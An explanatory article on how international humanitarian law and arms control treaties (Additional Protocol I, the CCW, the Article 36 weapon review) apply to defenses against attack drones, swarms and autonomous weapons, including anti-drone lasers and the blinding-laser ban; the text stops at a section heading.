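# How arms control law constrains defenses against autonomous weapons and swarms

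## The drones, the defenses and the law that applies

Armies, police forces and power companies defend against attack drones with guns, missiles, lasers, jammers and other drones. Two overlapping bodies of international law affect what they may use. Arms control law limits the weapons that a state may own or transfer. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war fight. Neither has a general exemption for defensive weapons. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (AP I), the 1977 treaty that sets out the main targeting rules for wars between states, defines an attack as any act of violence against the enemy, "whether in offence or in defence". A crew that shoots at an incoming enemy drone is therefore carrying out an attack and must follow the rules on attacks.

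The dispute over how far those rules constrain a defender has intensified since states began drafting rules on weapons that choose their own targets. Readers need some engineering terms and rather more legal ones to follow it.

### What is flying in

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, distinguishes two meanings of "drone" in the Lieber Institute's *The Drone Threat, the Laser Response, and the Law* (2025). The older meaning is a remotely piloted aircraft. An operator at a ground station flies it, fires its weapon at a target on the ground and brings it back for another mission. The American Reaper is the standard example. The other meaning is a one-way attack drone, which carries its warhead into the target and explodes there. Russia's Geran-2, the Russian name for the Iranian Shahed-136, is 3.5 metres long, weighs about 200 kilograms, steers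 by inertial and satellite navigation, and costs between $20,000 and $30,000. Boothby considers a machine that navigates to a target and explodes on it to be a cruise missile, subject to the same legal requirements as a Tomahawk.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets IHL, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention once a person has switched them on. The ICRC's October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, explains that such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect a match for a "target profile", such as the shape, speed, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. Its user cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. The definition covers landmines and Israel's Harpy, which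 searches for enemy radars and dives into one when it finds it. It also covers several defenses, including the automatic guns that protect warships and the "active protection systems" that shoot down rockets aimed at a tank. It excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked, so a Geran-2 heading for coordinates that someone entered before launch is not an autonomous weapon.

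The number of drones in an attack is separate from how autonomous they are. In a mass attack, many drones fly at once, each on its own course, to overwhelm the defense. Russia's night raids on Ukrainian cities, for example, use hundreds of drones at a time. In a swarm, the drones coordinate with one another. Swarms in this sense are newer and much smaller than mass attacks. Ukrainian units have used software from the company Swarmer that lets a handful of drones determine together which of them strikes and when.

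News reports tend to call any large raid a swarm. Boothby finds no legal significance in the label, because an attacker may use overwhelming force as long as each weapon is aimed at a lawful target. Actual coordination among the drones may matter more legally. Complex swarms can show emergent behavior, which is group behavior that nobody programmed into any one drone. The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a weapon, or direct and limit them as IHL requires. That argument applies equally to swarms of interceptors.

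### How a defense works

Stopping a drone takes five steps. Radars, microphones, cameras or radio receivers detect an object. A computer joins successive sightings into a track and predicts where the object will be next. A person or a computer then identifies it (a bird, a hobbyist's quadcopter, a friendly aircraft, a Geran-2), decides whether to engage it and with what, and defeats it.

Defenders have little time to respond. A Shahed-type drone cruises at roughly 50 metres a second, so a radar crew that detects one 10 kilometres away has 200 seconds before it arrives. If forty arrive together and one battery has to deal with them all, it has five seconds for each. Huijgen and Janssens (2021), two researchers at the Dutch institute TNO, concluded in *The Juridical Landscape of Countering Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that the window may be too short to leave the job to a human alone. Navies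 have long faced the same problem with missiles. The Dutch navy's Goalkeeper gun automatically detects and destroys a target, then selects the next one.

The means of defeat work in quite different ways:

- Guns put a stream of shells in the drone's path, often with fuses that burst the shell close to the target.
- Missiles home on the drone by radar or heat and destroy it with a warhead or by impact.
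- Interceptor drones chase the attacker and ram it or explode beside it, usually at a far lower price than a missile.
- High-energy lasers hold a beam on one spot until the heat burns through the skin or wrecks a component.
- High-power microwave weapons send out a pulse that overloads the drone's electronics, and one pulse can catch several drones.
- Jamming drowns the drone's control link or satellite-navigation signal in noise.
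- Spoofing feeds the drone a false navigation signal, so that it flies to the wrong place.

Jamming the control link doesn't stop a drone that can operate without one, and Huijgen and Janssens warned in 2021 that many military and even commercial drones no longer need a permanent link. This explains the interest in weapons that physically destroy drones, and in automating those weapons.

According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons in service fire at missiles, radars or warships, in places where there are no civilians or where the military has kept them out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor who can stop them. Huijgen and Janssens likewise note that Goalkeeper fires over open sea, at the last moment, with few or no civilian objects around. A city's air defense can also be fixed in place and supervised, but the military cannot keep civilians out of the area.

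### Three legal questions

Discussions of counter-drone law often run three questions together.

Weapons law, the part of IHL that deals with weapons as such, determines whether a weapon is lawful before anyone fires it. It forbids weapons that cause injury or suffering with no military purpose. It also forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users cannot direct them at a specific military objective or cannot limit their effects as the law requires. Boothby adds a rule on severe environmental damage, but ordinary warheads cause far less damage than that. Some treaties also ban or restrict particular weapons; one prohibits lasers designed to blind. An ordinary anti-aircraft gun easily passes all of these tests, since its crew can aim it at a drone.

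Targeting law determines whether a particular use of a weapon is lawful. It is the part of international humanitarian law (IHL) that governs whom and what a party may attack, and with what care. Legality can change from one shot to the next, so a burst from a lawful gun can still be unlawful.

Aviation law, telecommunications law and national law govern who may use a given defense and where, and in peacetime they often decide whether it can be used. These laws seldom restrict an army at war over its own territory. They do restrict a power company with a jammer, because many countries treat a drone as an aircraft that private parties may not bring down, and reserve the radio spectrum for license holders.

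The right of self-defense settles none of the three. Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state that suffers an armed attack may use force in response. Huijgen and Janssens call this the legal basis and distinguish it from the legal regime, the rules on where, how and against whom the state may use that force. The regime is the same for the aggressor and the victim.

### The rules on attacks, in one city

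Suppose two states that have both joined AP I are at war. At two in the morning, forty one-way attack drones approach a port city of half a million people. Some are heading for an air base on the edge of the city and some for an electricity substation. The defenders have rooftop guns, a battery of interceptor drones and several jammers.

Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires both sides to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that does not meet both conditions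 is a civilian object.

The defenders' targets easily meet the definition of a military objective. Enemy weapons, like tanks, warships and military radars, are military objectives by nature, and their status hardly varies with context. A hotel that houses troops, by contrast, is a military objective only by use, and stops being one when the troops leave. The defenders must still identify their targets correctly, since an ambulance helicopter or a television crew's quadcopter may be flying nearby. The attackers face a harder legal question. The air base is a military objective by nature, but the substation is one only if it serves the military, for instance by powering the base. Even then, Boothby argues, the attackers must ask what they gain by hitting it. If the base has generators, the gain may be small, while a power cut at minus 10 degrees is very hard on civilians.

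The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Compliance depends on what was foreseeable beforehand, so a bad outcome alone does not make a shot unlawful. The rule also applies to defenders, because a gun that fires at a drone above apartment blocks sends shells and wreckage down onto the buildings.

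States interpret "military advantage" in the proportionality test differently. When Australia joined AP I, it declared that the term means the advantage from the attack as a whole, including the security of the attacking forces. Belgium also considers the attack in its totality. (The declarations are in the treaty database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.) Under that reading, a gun crew could weigh the burst that downs the seventeenth drone as part of defending the base against the whole raid, which makes the burst easier to justify. The ICRC accepts that strikes in a concerted operation may belong together, but insists that an "attack as a whole" must be a finite event with defined limits, so a whole winter of air defense would not qualify.

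Article 57 also requires precautions from those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. They must also give effective warning when an attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible at the time, given both humanitarian and military considerations. A crew with five seconds per drone can verify very little. The duty also falls on the officers, who could do much more because they had months to choose gun sites, set arcs of fire over the harbor and buy shells that destroy themselves in the air. The ICRC argues that using a fast autonomous weapon cannot justify skipping a precaution that another available weapon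 would have allowed.

Article 58 requires the side under attack to avoid, to the maximum extent feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. A gun on a rooftop is a military objective, but no one can defend a city entirely from outside it. Austria saw this difficulty and, when it ratified, made the duty subject to "the requirements of national defense".

Long before a raid, Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to conduct a legal review, which determines whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The review considers the weapon's normal or expected use, so a gun approved for use at sea must be reviewed again before it is mounted on a roof. Software can also require review. Huijgen and Janssens consider a program a means of warfare if it forms an integral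 part of the targeting decision, but not if it only collects data. A state must also repeat the review after a modification that alters how the weapon works or what effects it has. An update to the program that tells a Geran-2 from a light aircraft could therefore require a new review of an automatic gun. Human rights law, which governs the police in peacetime, has no equivalent procedure.

### Which states these rules bind

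According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, AP I had 175 parties by June 2025. They include Russia, Ukraine, China, Britain, France and Germany. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. Several of the states that build, buy or face the most attack drones are therefore outside the treaty. For example, AP I does not bind Israel or Iran as a treaty when they exchange fire.

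Customary law fills most of the gap. A rule becomes customary when states generally follow it because they accept it as law, and it then binds even states that never signed a treaty containing it. Lawyers find evidence of custom in military manuals, official statements and states' conduct. The basic rule of distinction is customary beyond serious dispute, and the ICRC's study of customary IHL also lists proportionality (Rule 14), precautions (Rules 15 to 21) and the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature (Rule 71). The United States has objected to the study's methods, so it may not accept every rule as the ICRC words it. Still, if the port city belonged to a state outside AP I, its gun crews would have to follow much the same principles.

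Whether states outside AP I must conduct legal reviews of new weapons is less certain. Huijgen and Janssens side with those who think Article 36 codified existing customary law. The ICRC holds that the obligation applies to parties to AP I, but it urges all other states to conduct reviews too, calling them a critical tool. The difference is smaller in practice because the United States, which is not a party, reviews its new weapons as a matter of its own policy.

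### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Most of the argument about new rules takes place under a different treaty, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention itself contains the general provisions, and the protocols attached to it contain the bans and restrictions. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war.

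States ratify each protocol separately, as a VOA editorial explained when the United States joined the last three of the five in January 2009. Membership therefore varies. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed 128 parties to the convention in March 2025 but only 111 to Protocol IV, on blinding lasers. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Turkey and Ukraine are parties to the convention, but Iran and North Korea are not. The original protocols covered only wars between states, and a 2001 amendment extended the convention to civil wars and other internal conflicts. An ICRC fact sheet describes the rules as now applying in every armed conflict, which slightly overstates their reach because only 90 states had accepted the amendment by UNODA's count.

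Any party to the CCW may propose a new protocol. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has worked under the CCW on autonomous weapons, and it has produced draft rules that could one day cover automatic air defenses. Adopting the draft as a protocol would require consensus among the parties.

The consensus rule is mostly habit. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) set no voting majority and referred back to Article 8 of the convention. When the conference adopted them, its president stated for the record that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and "had not taken any decision by vote", as the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 1st Meeting* (2007) shows. The GGE's mandate, in a report from the United Nations (2025), also requires the group to adopt its own report by consensus. In the CCW, consensus comes close to giving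 each state a veto, although in general UN usage it means agreement without a vote, "but not necessarily unanimity", according to a 1974 legal opinion quoted in a later paper for the UN's conference on disaster risk (WCDRR).

At the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, a majority of states backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), written by a supporter of the treaty, describes how the text changed on the last night. "Protocol" became "instrument", and at about half past three in the morning "negotiate" became "elaborate", because Russia would not accept "negotiate" or any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the GGE now has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument,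 and that states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. By contrast, draft rules for a review conference of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, which states negotiated outside the CCW, allow decisions on substance by a two-thirds majority.

### Limits on having and limits on using

In principle, arms control law governs whether a state may develop, produce, stockpile or transfer a weapon, in peace as well as in war, while IHL limits what the parties to a conflict may do with the weapons they have. The mine-ban treaty combines both kinds of rule, prohibiting the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. AP I's targeting rules belong only to IHL.

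The CCW has elements of both humanitarian law and arms control. UNODA calls it an instrument of humanitarian law, and most of its rules concern the use of weapons, but Protocol IV prohibits both the use and the transfer of blinding lasers. It does not prohibit developing or stockpiling them, as the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* notes.

For defenders, the distinction is also less clear in two other cases. First, the Article 36 review applies the rules on use to procurement, so doubt about whether a gun could lawfully fire over a city may stop an army from buying it. Second, most states import their air defenses. A ban on transferring some class of interceptor would prevent countries that have to buy them from getting them, but countries that build their own could keep making them.

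## Four views on whether the law hinders defense

Lawyers, governments and campaigners disagree about whether existing law leaves air-defense crews almost free or limits them in ways that matter. They also disagree about whether the rules on autonomous weapons that states are now drafting would disable the fastest defenses or mainly restrain attackers. An answer to one question doesn't settle the other. The United States considers existing law sufficient and fears that new limits would weaken defenses. The ICRC thinks existing law already binds defenders quite tightly and wants more rules, but says it does not want to ban every autonomous weapon.

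### Existing law is enough

In the second part of his article for the Lieber Institute, William Boothby makes the most detailed legal case that the law leaves defenders free to act. Ukraine fires at Russian drones with Stinger missiles, Patriot and Iris-T batteries, anti-aircraft guns on tracked vehicles, heavy machine guns with thermal sights, and even assault rifles. Armies have used broadly similar weapons against aircraft for many years, and Boothby finds nothing in weapons law against them. He thinks weapons law also permits high-energy lasers. The rule against unnecessary suffering concerns injury to people, so it has little bearing on a laser aimed at a drone. He thinks such a laser is unlikely to be indiscriminate by nature, and that the ban on blinding lasers is very unlikely to apply because it isn't designed to blind.

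The duties of care still apply, and Boothby takes them seriously. Wreckage can kill people on the ground, and a beam that reaches four kilometres might damage an airliner beyond the target. He wants users to choose carefully where they site the laser and in which airspace they engage, to write firing protocols, and to warn civil aviation. But he deals with falling wreckage mainly under Article 58, which requires a state to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations only "to the maximum extent feasible". Boothby takes those words to mean that the duty "should not prejudice the successful engagement of the inbound weapons". On this reading, a defender must do what it reasonably can to protect the people below, but it does not have to let the drone through.

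The United States and Russia take a similar view of autonomous weapons. Both are among the states that oppose new binding rules on the ground that existing law suffices (Reuters, 2026). In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States wrote that IHL "already provides the applicable framework" for these weapons. It mainly argues that the law binds people, not machines, so the people who use a Patriot battery must judge whether a strike is proportionate. States have relied for decades on weapons that select and engage targets, including Patriot and Aegis (the air-defense system on American destroyers), without legal controversy, and the United States treats this as evidence that the law permits them. It adds that IHL may encourage the use of such weapons where they are more precise than the alternatives.

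The United States has nonetheless joined Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Britain in proposing draft articles that spell out how the existing rules apply. Under these articles, a combatant who relies on a machine to choose targets must do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether the reliance is lawful may depend on how well the machine is expected to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. The last two factors help justify such reliance by a gun crew that has five seconds for each drone.

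Russia was blunter in a paper it wrote for the GGE before its 2024 submission: "We consider the existing legal regulation to be sufficient." In the 2024 submission, it sees no convincing reason for immediate bans or for adapting IHL to autonomous weapons. It calls human control an important constraint but wants each state to choose the method, such as limiting the types of target or the area and duration of operation instead of keeping a person at a console. It also considers an international procedure for legal reviews unnecessary, and observes that Article 36 does not specify how states should conduct a review or require them to publish the result.

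Gerald Mako of Cambridge University argues that Russia's own conduct undermines this case. In *No New Rules Needed* (2026), published in the Lieber Institute's online journal Articles of War, he points to the short-range drones that killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in Ukraine in 2025. Russian crews control some of their drones through a fiber-optic cable that can't be jammed, so the pilot can break off an attack at any moment. Russia recommends this kind of safeguard in Geneva, yet Mako reports that crews have used these drones to hunt civilians. His evidence shows that technical safeguards can't stop people who intend to break the law. It is weaker evidence for a new treaty, because a pilot who chases a civilian over a live video link already violates the rule of distinction, and rules on machines that choose their own targets wouldn't apply to that pilot.

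### Defenders owe care to the people underneath

A civilian whom a diverted drone kills is as dead as one whom the attacker hit on purpose. Maxime Nijs, a researcher at Ghent University, works out the legal consequences in Articles of War's *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (2026). He imagines a state that jams satellite navigation to protect a military headquarters and so sends an enemy drone into an apartment building. The jammer itself breaks nothing. But Nijs argues that an operation is an attack if physical harm is reasonably foreseeable, and a commander who jams explosive drones can foresee that some will crash. (Boothby, writing about similar operations in cyberspace, holds that a party which only parries a blow is not attacking anyone.)

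Nijs calls jamming a lawful defensive operation in principle, and he finds no breach of the rule of distinction in his example, because the defender aimed at the drones, not the apartments. But under his view the defender has further duties. The proportionality rule applies to the jamming, and the defender must also consider other means of defense. The commander of a headquarters in a crowded district might therefore have to use guns or directed-energy weapons instead, if they are available and likely to hurt fewer people.

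This position and Boothby's differ on more than the meaning of "attack". Article 58 requires only what is feasible, but the proportionality rule has no such qualifier. If the expected harm is excessive, the defender may not go ahead, even when nothing else would stop the drone.

The ICRC reasons similarly about automatic weapons, arguing that each engagement is a separate attack and that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon. Whoever switches on an automatic gun must therefore be satisfied beforehand that every engagement it might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it stays on. This is harder to predict in war than on a test range, because the enemy will try to hack, spoof or deceive the system. If a commander can choose between two autonomous weapons, the duty to take precautions may also require choosing the one that an operator can quickly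 deactivate. On this view, an army choosing interceptors for use over a city would have a legal reason to prefer a model that the crew can call off in flight.

Huijgen and Janssens raise a similar worry from an engineering perspective. A counter-drone system on land would have to tell military objects from civilian ones, estimate the damage an engagement might cause, and judge whether that damage is excessive. They question whether a machine can assess military advantage at all, since the advantage may lie at the tactical or even strategic level, well beyond a single engagement between a gun and a drone.

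This reasoning is strongest where a defender has a real choice, such as between a jammer and a gun or between one arc of fire and another. It is weaker where the only alternative is to let the warhead arrive. A drone that nobody stops also kills people, and the people underneath are usually the defender's own citizens, whom the government has every reason to protect. In Nijs's example, however, the jammer protects a headquarters, and an army protecting its headquarters may give less weight to the lives of people nearby than those people would.

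### Limits on autonomy would hit defense first

The basic objection to new limits on autonomous weapons is that combat may become too fast for human operators to keep up. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then at the US Naval War College, gave an early version of this argument in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). The same year, American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a ban would not work, partly because automation would arrive in small steps, and that states should build on the existing laws of war instead.

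In a chapter for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-accredited research centre, Huijgen and Janssens apply the point about speed to drone defense and expect effective counter-drone systems to need some autonomy. They don't conclude that a treaty would be harmful, and they leave open whether legal limits would hinder defense. They ask for more procedure, with armies bringing in lawyers before engineers settle the design, and developers registering their research design in advance with a trusted party so that others can later contest claims about safety and reliability.

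A careless limit on autonomous weapons would probably hurt the defender more than the attacker. A Geran-2 drone flying to coordinates that someone entered weeks earlier is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, no matter how many fly with it. The defender learns what is coming, and from where, only when the drones appear on radar, and so has a much greater need for machines that can choose targets. A broad rule against such machines could allow a mass raid while banning the guns used to defend against it.

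The United States told the Secretary-General that less human involvement is sometimes more appropriate. Its examples were Patriot, Aegis and the Phalanx gun on warships, air defenses that strike incoming missiles much faster and more accurately than a gunner could by hand. It expects more such cases as the technology improves. The submission also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator who approves each strike by pressing a button reflexively may control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment. Automating basic tasks can give the same person time to understand the wider situation. A treaty that required control could therefore lead operators to approve strikes with very little thought. The United States also argues that bans might harm civilians by holding back precise weapons and favoring "dumb" ones.

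This reasoning shaped the talks in March 2026, when the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations rejected the phrase as too weak to protect civilians, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Mako and Aasim Al-Thani in Articles of War, traces the recurring American arguments, including that fixed standards of control would handicap forces whose adversaries accept no such standards. The paper adds its own example of why a single standard fits badly. A counter-drone system in a high-threat environment may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, over a complex urban area.

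Mako and Al-Thani are less sure that a flexible standard works when there are many targets. They write that Israeli operators in Gaza often spent about twenty seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target, and frequently did little more than approve its recommendations. An air-defense crew facing a mass drone raid is under even greater time pressure. But the comparison is limited because Lavender's operators were approving strikes on people, with families and neighbors around them, while an air-defense crew is approving shots at machines.

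One way to address the concern that new law would hinder air defense is to exclude existing systems from any new instrument, as Russia has asked. The Russian Federation (2018) argued that existing military systems with a high degree of automation "should not be classified as LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapons systems). By 2024 the Russian Federation was arguing that states should not place these systems in a special category that needs immediate restrictions. It reasoned that automation makes them discriminating and accurate enough to comply with IHL.

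Russia's proposed definition excludes far more than air defenses. It covers only fully autonomous unmanned machines that operate without any operator involvement, and it leaves out "ordnance". Most automatic air defenses would fall outside it because a person supervises them. Many attack weapons would probably fall outside it too, since a one-way attack drone is arguably ordnance. A state that wanted to protect only its air defenses would need a much narrower exclusion.

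### A treaty could restrain the attack and spare the defense

Supporters of a treaty reply that they are not asking for the total ban that defenders fear. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC said in August 2026 that the organisation does not seek to ban all autonomous weapons, but that bans are essential for weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain, and for weapons that target people (Al-Monitor, 2026).

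The ICRC wants restrictions on the autonomous weapons it would not ban, and the most important one for air defense limits their targets. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to use these weapons only against military objectives by nature. A civilian bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target when somebody activates the weapon but an ordinary bus again when the weapon strikes, whereas an incoming missile remains a military objective throughout. Under this restriction, an automatic gun could still shoot at missiles and attack drones, but the proposed ban on targeting people would rule out a drone that hunts infantry on its own.

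Defenders would gain something from that asymmetry if states complied with the rules, since their soldiers would no longer face autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC also warns that armed groups, criminals and police forces may acquire these weapons once armies have developed them. Its main argument is that civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers need protection, and the benefit to air defense is more of a by-product.

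Earlier bans are the best evidence that states can draw such a line. According to the ICRC, prohibitions on weapons that injure people "have not hindered" the development of similar technology for use against objects. Most states banned anti-personnel mines and kept anti-vehicle mines. The ban on blinding lasers did not prevent the development of lasers for use against equipment. The laser case is especially relevant because the lasers still allowed include an air-defense weapon. But it may also be a comparatively easy case, because a laser meant to blind is designed differently from one meant to burn through a drone. Developers might be able to adapt the software that guides an interceptor toward a drone so that it guides the same interceptor toward a truck or a person.

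Clearer rules could help armies as well as restrict them. States disagree about what limits IHL already places on autonomous weapons, and the ICRC argues that an agreed text would give developers and users legal certainty. A government about to spend heavily on automatic guns might welcome a treaty that explicitly permits them. Today it has to rely on its own lawyers' interpretation of the rules, which its allies may not share.

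Campaigners want prohibitions that go beyond existing law. In its January 2026 *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the structure of the GGE's draft but complained that the draft's first five paragraphs of prohibitions and obligations largely repeat existing IHL. The United States and its partners see spelling out existing IHL as the purpose of the exercise. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published just before the Review Conference, warned that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to new military technology.

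They also want a treaty soon. The ICRC holds that the most successful bans came before armies had fielded the weapon, as with certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995. Anti-personnel mines have been much harder to eliminate, because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their potential adversaries do. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from a coalition of campaign groups, called on states to open negotiations in November and reported that autonomous weapons were already reaching the battlefield in Ukraine. By the ICRC's account, their arrival makes a treaty both more urgent and harder to get. The history of mines also lends some weight to the American worry about adversaries, because a defender who gives up a useful weapon gains little if the attacker stays outside the treaty.

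The kind of treaty that campaigners want would probably cover air defenses. In a statement to the GGE, Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged states to keep a broad characterisation of autonomous weapons as the scope of their work. An automatic gun that selects its own targets would fit such a characterisation and would have to meet the treaty's conditions. Russia would exclude the same gun from the scope.

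Those conditions make the promise to spare the defense doubtful. Besides limiting targets, the ICRC's position paper would limit how long an autonomous weapon operates, over how large an area and how many times it may engage. It would also allow such weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A warship in the open sea could meet all these conditions, but rooftop guns in a port city could not. A low cap on engagements would also help an attacker who plans to send more drones than the defense can handle.

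In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC asked states to add only two provisions to the draft, the ban on targeting people and the limit to military objectives by nature. It did not include the condition about civilians, although the working paper cites the position paper for further details. How well a treaty would protect a city's air defense therefore depends a good deal on which of the ICRC's proposals states adopt.

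### Where the views part

Six questions divide these positions.

1. Do existing treaties ban or restrict any of the main defenses? Boothby thinks the ban on blinding lasers is very unlikely to touch anti-drone lasers, but he tells reviewers to check each system against the separate duty to avoid blinding people by accident.
2. When a defender jams or shoots down a drone, what does it owe the people on whom the drone or its wreckage may fall? Nijs applies the full rules on attacks to much of the jamming of armed drones, while Boothby would exempt a defender who only parries and says that care for those below should not get in the way of a successful interception.
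3. How much of the decision to fire may a crew leave to a machine under the law as it stands? The United States and the ICRC agree that people, not machines, must apply the law. They disagree about how tightly this confines a weapon once a person has switched it on.
4. Would the draft rules leave automatic air defenses alone, permit them on conditions that a city can meet, or push them out of populated areas?
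5. What may police forces, airports and power companies do against drones in peacetime? The four views are mostly about armies at war, so they give these defenders little guidance.
6. Does the law, present or future, shift the balance between attack and defense? Supporters of a treaty expect it to restrain the more dangerous uses of autonomy, and its opponents expect careful states to disarm themselves while others carry on.

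## Lasers and other weapons that existing treaties restrict

Of the defenses now used against drones, lasers are the only ones with a treaty specifically about them. States adopted CCW Protocol IV, on blinding laser weapons, in 1995, when the first portable lasers meant to damage eyes were about to go on sale. The drafters were thinking of infantry, but a beam that can burn through a drone's wing at two kilometres can also burn a retina, so a lawyer reviewing an anti-drone laser has to start with the protocol. Treaties on explosive bullets, cluster munitions and incendiary weapons could in principle affect the guns, missiles and interceptor drones also used against drones.

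### The lasers and where they stand

A high-energy laser weapon needs a good deal of equipment besides the laser. In Israel's Iron Beam, a radar finds the target and a thermal camera follows it while two lasers heat it. Business Standard's *A laser dome* (2026) also lists adaptive optics, which are mirrors that change shape many times a second to cancel the blurring caused by moving air. Britain's DragonFire merges several beams into one, with their light waves in step, and its stated precision is enough to hit a £1 coin a kilometre away. Fog, dust and cloud weaken any such beam.

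South Korea has gone furthest with counter-drone lasers. Its Block-I, also called Cheongwang, is a fixed 20-kilowatt laser with a range of two to three kilometres. The South Korean military has used it since 2024 at important sites, including one near the president's office, according to Adamowski (2026), in *Hanwha plans to build armored vehicle carrying a counter-drone laser*. In an army exercise in October 2026, Block-I and a 30-kilowatt laser on a vehicle shot down all three target drones, according to manufacturer figures reported by Nam (2026), in *Hanwha Systems' laser weapon intercepts all target drones in live demonstration*. This demonstration is weak evidence of how the lasers would perform against a raid of forty drones.

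Israel's military received one Iron Beam, a 100-kilowatt laser, in December 2025 but still could not use it operationally the following August, according to *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline* (Zomer, 2026). The chairman of Rafael, its manufacturer, had predicted that making it operational would take several days. Israel has meanwhile tested the laser with its Iron Dome missiles. *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam, pairing missiles with laser pulses* (Greenberg, 2026) describes the combination as meant for large numbers of incoming drones or missiles.

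Britain hasn't yet put its DragonFire laser on a warship. The Ministry of Defence gave the missile maker MBDA a £316 million contract in November 2025 and planned the first installation before the end of 2027, Janes reports. The contract covers two units, according to a ministerial answer of March 2026 in Parallel Parliament's *Lasers* (2026). In July the minister didn't give a date when a member of parliament asked for one, though the government's investment plan still listed "from 2027", according to Naval Technology. *UK Eyes Ground-Based Role for DragonFire Laser Weapon After Counter-Drone Naval Trials* (Servaes, 2026) reports that by November Britain was also exploring a land-based version.

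An adviser to Ukraine's president said in late 2026 that a Ukrainian-made laser had shot down a Russian jet-powered drone for the first time. *A Breakthrough for Air Defense?*, a paper from the Israeli security institute INSS, relays the report and adds that unofficial sources identified the drone as a jet version of the Geran.

### How states came to ban blinding lasers

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). The proposal made no progress for two decades. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction when Sweden and Switzerland tried again at a Red Cross conference in 1986.

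United States military lawyers considered blinding lasers lawful. The ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988) reproduces an opinion signed that year by Major General Hugh Overholt, the Army's senior lawyer. He argued that lasers were more humane than shell fragments and mines, which had always blinded soldiers and often killed them too. He also pointed out that a ban would have an odd result, because a laser measuring the range to a tank could lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it, but aiming the same laser at a soldier walking ten metres away would be unlawful.

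As late as January 1995, the American delegation was the only one to oppose a protocol on blinding lasers outright. Three things then changed its position. The Chinese company Norinco began advertising a "Portable Laser Disturber" that would "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers, which showed that other armies would soon have such weapons. In May, Human Rights Watch published a report on ten American programs, including a rifle-mounted laser that could blind at up to a kilometre. At the end of July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, William Perry. On September 1, three weeks before the conference opened in Vienna, Perry announced that the Pentagon would prohibit lasers specifically designed to blind permanently. In October the Pentagon canceled the rifle-mounted laser, a program that Arkin puts at $250 million.

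Jan Lodal, a Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding people, whether or not it was legal. His remark qualifies the hopeful lesson that treaty supporters draw from the case, because the great powers gave up a weapon their commanders had not asked for and deliberately kept the ones they wanted. Perry's announcement listed range-finding, targeting and "target destruction" among the uses of lasers that American forces relied on, and shooting down drones with a laser is a form of target destruction.

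### The design test and the transfer ban

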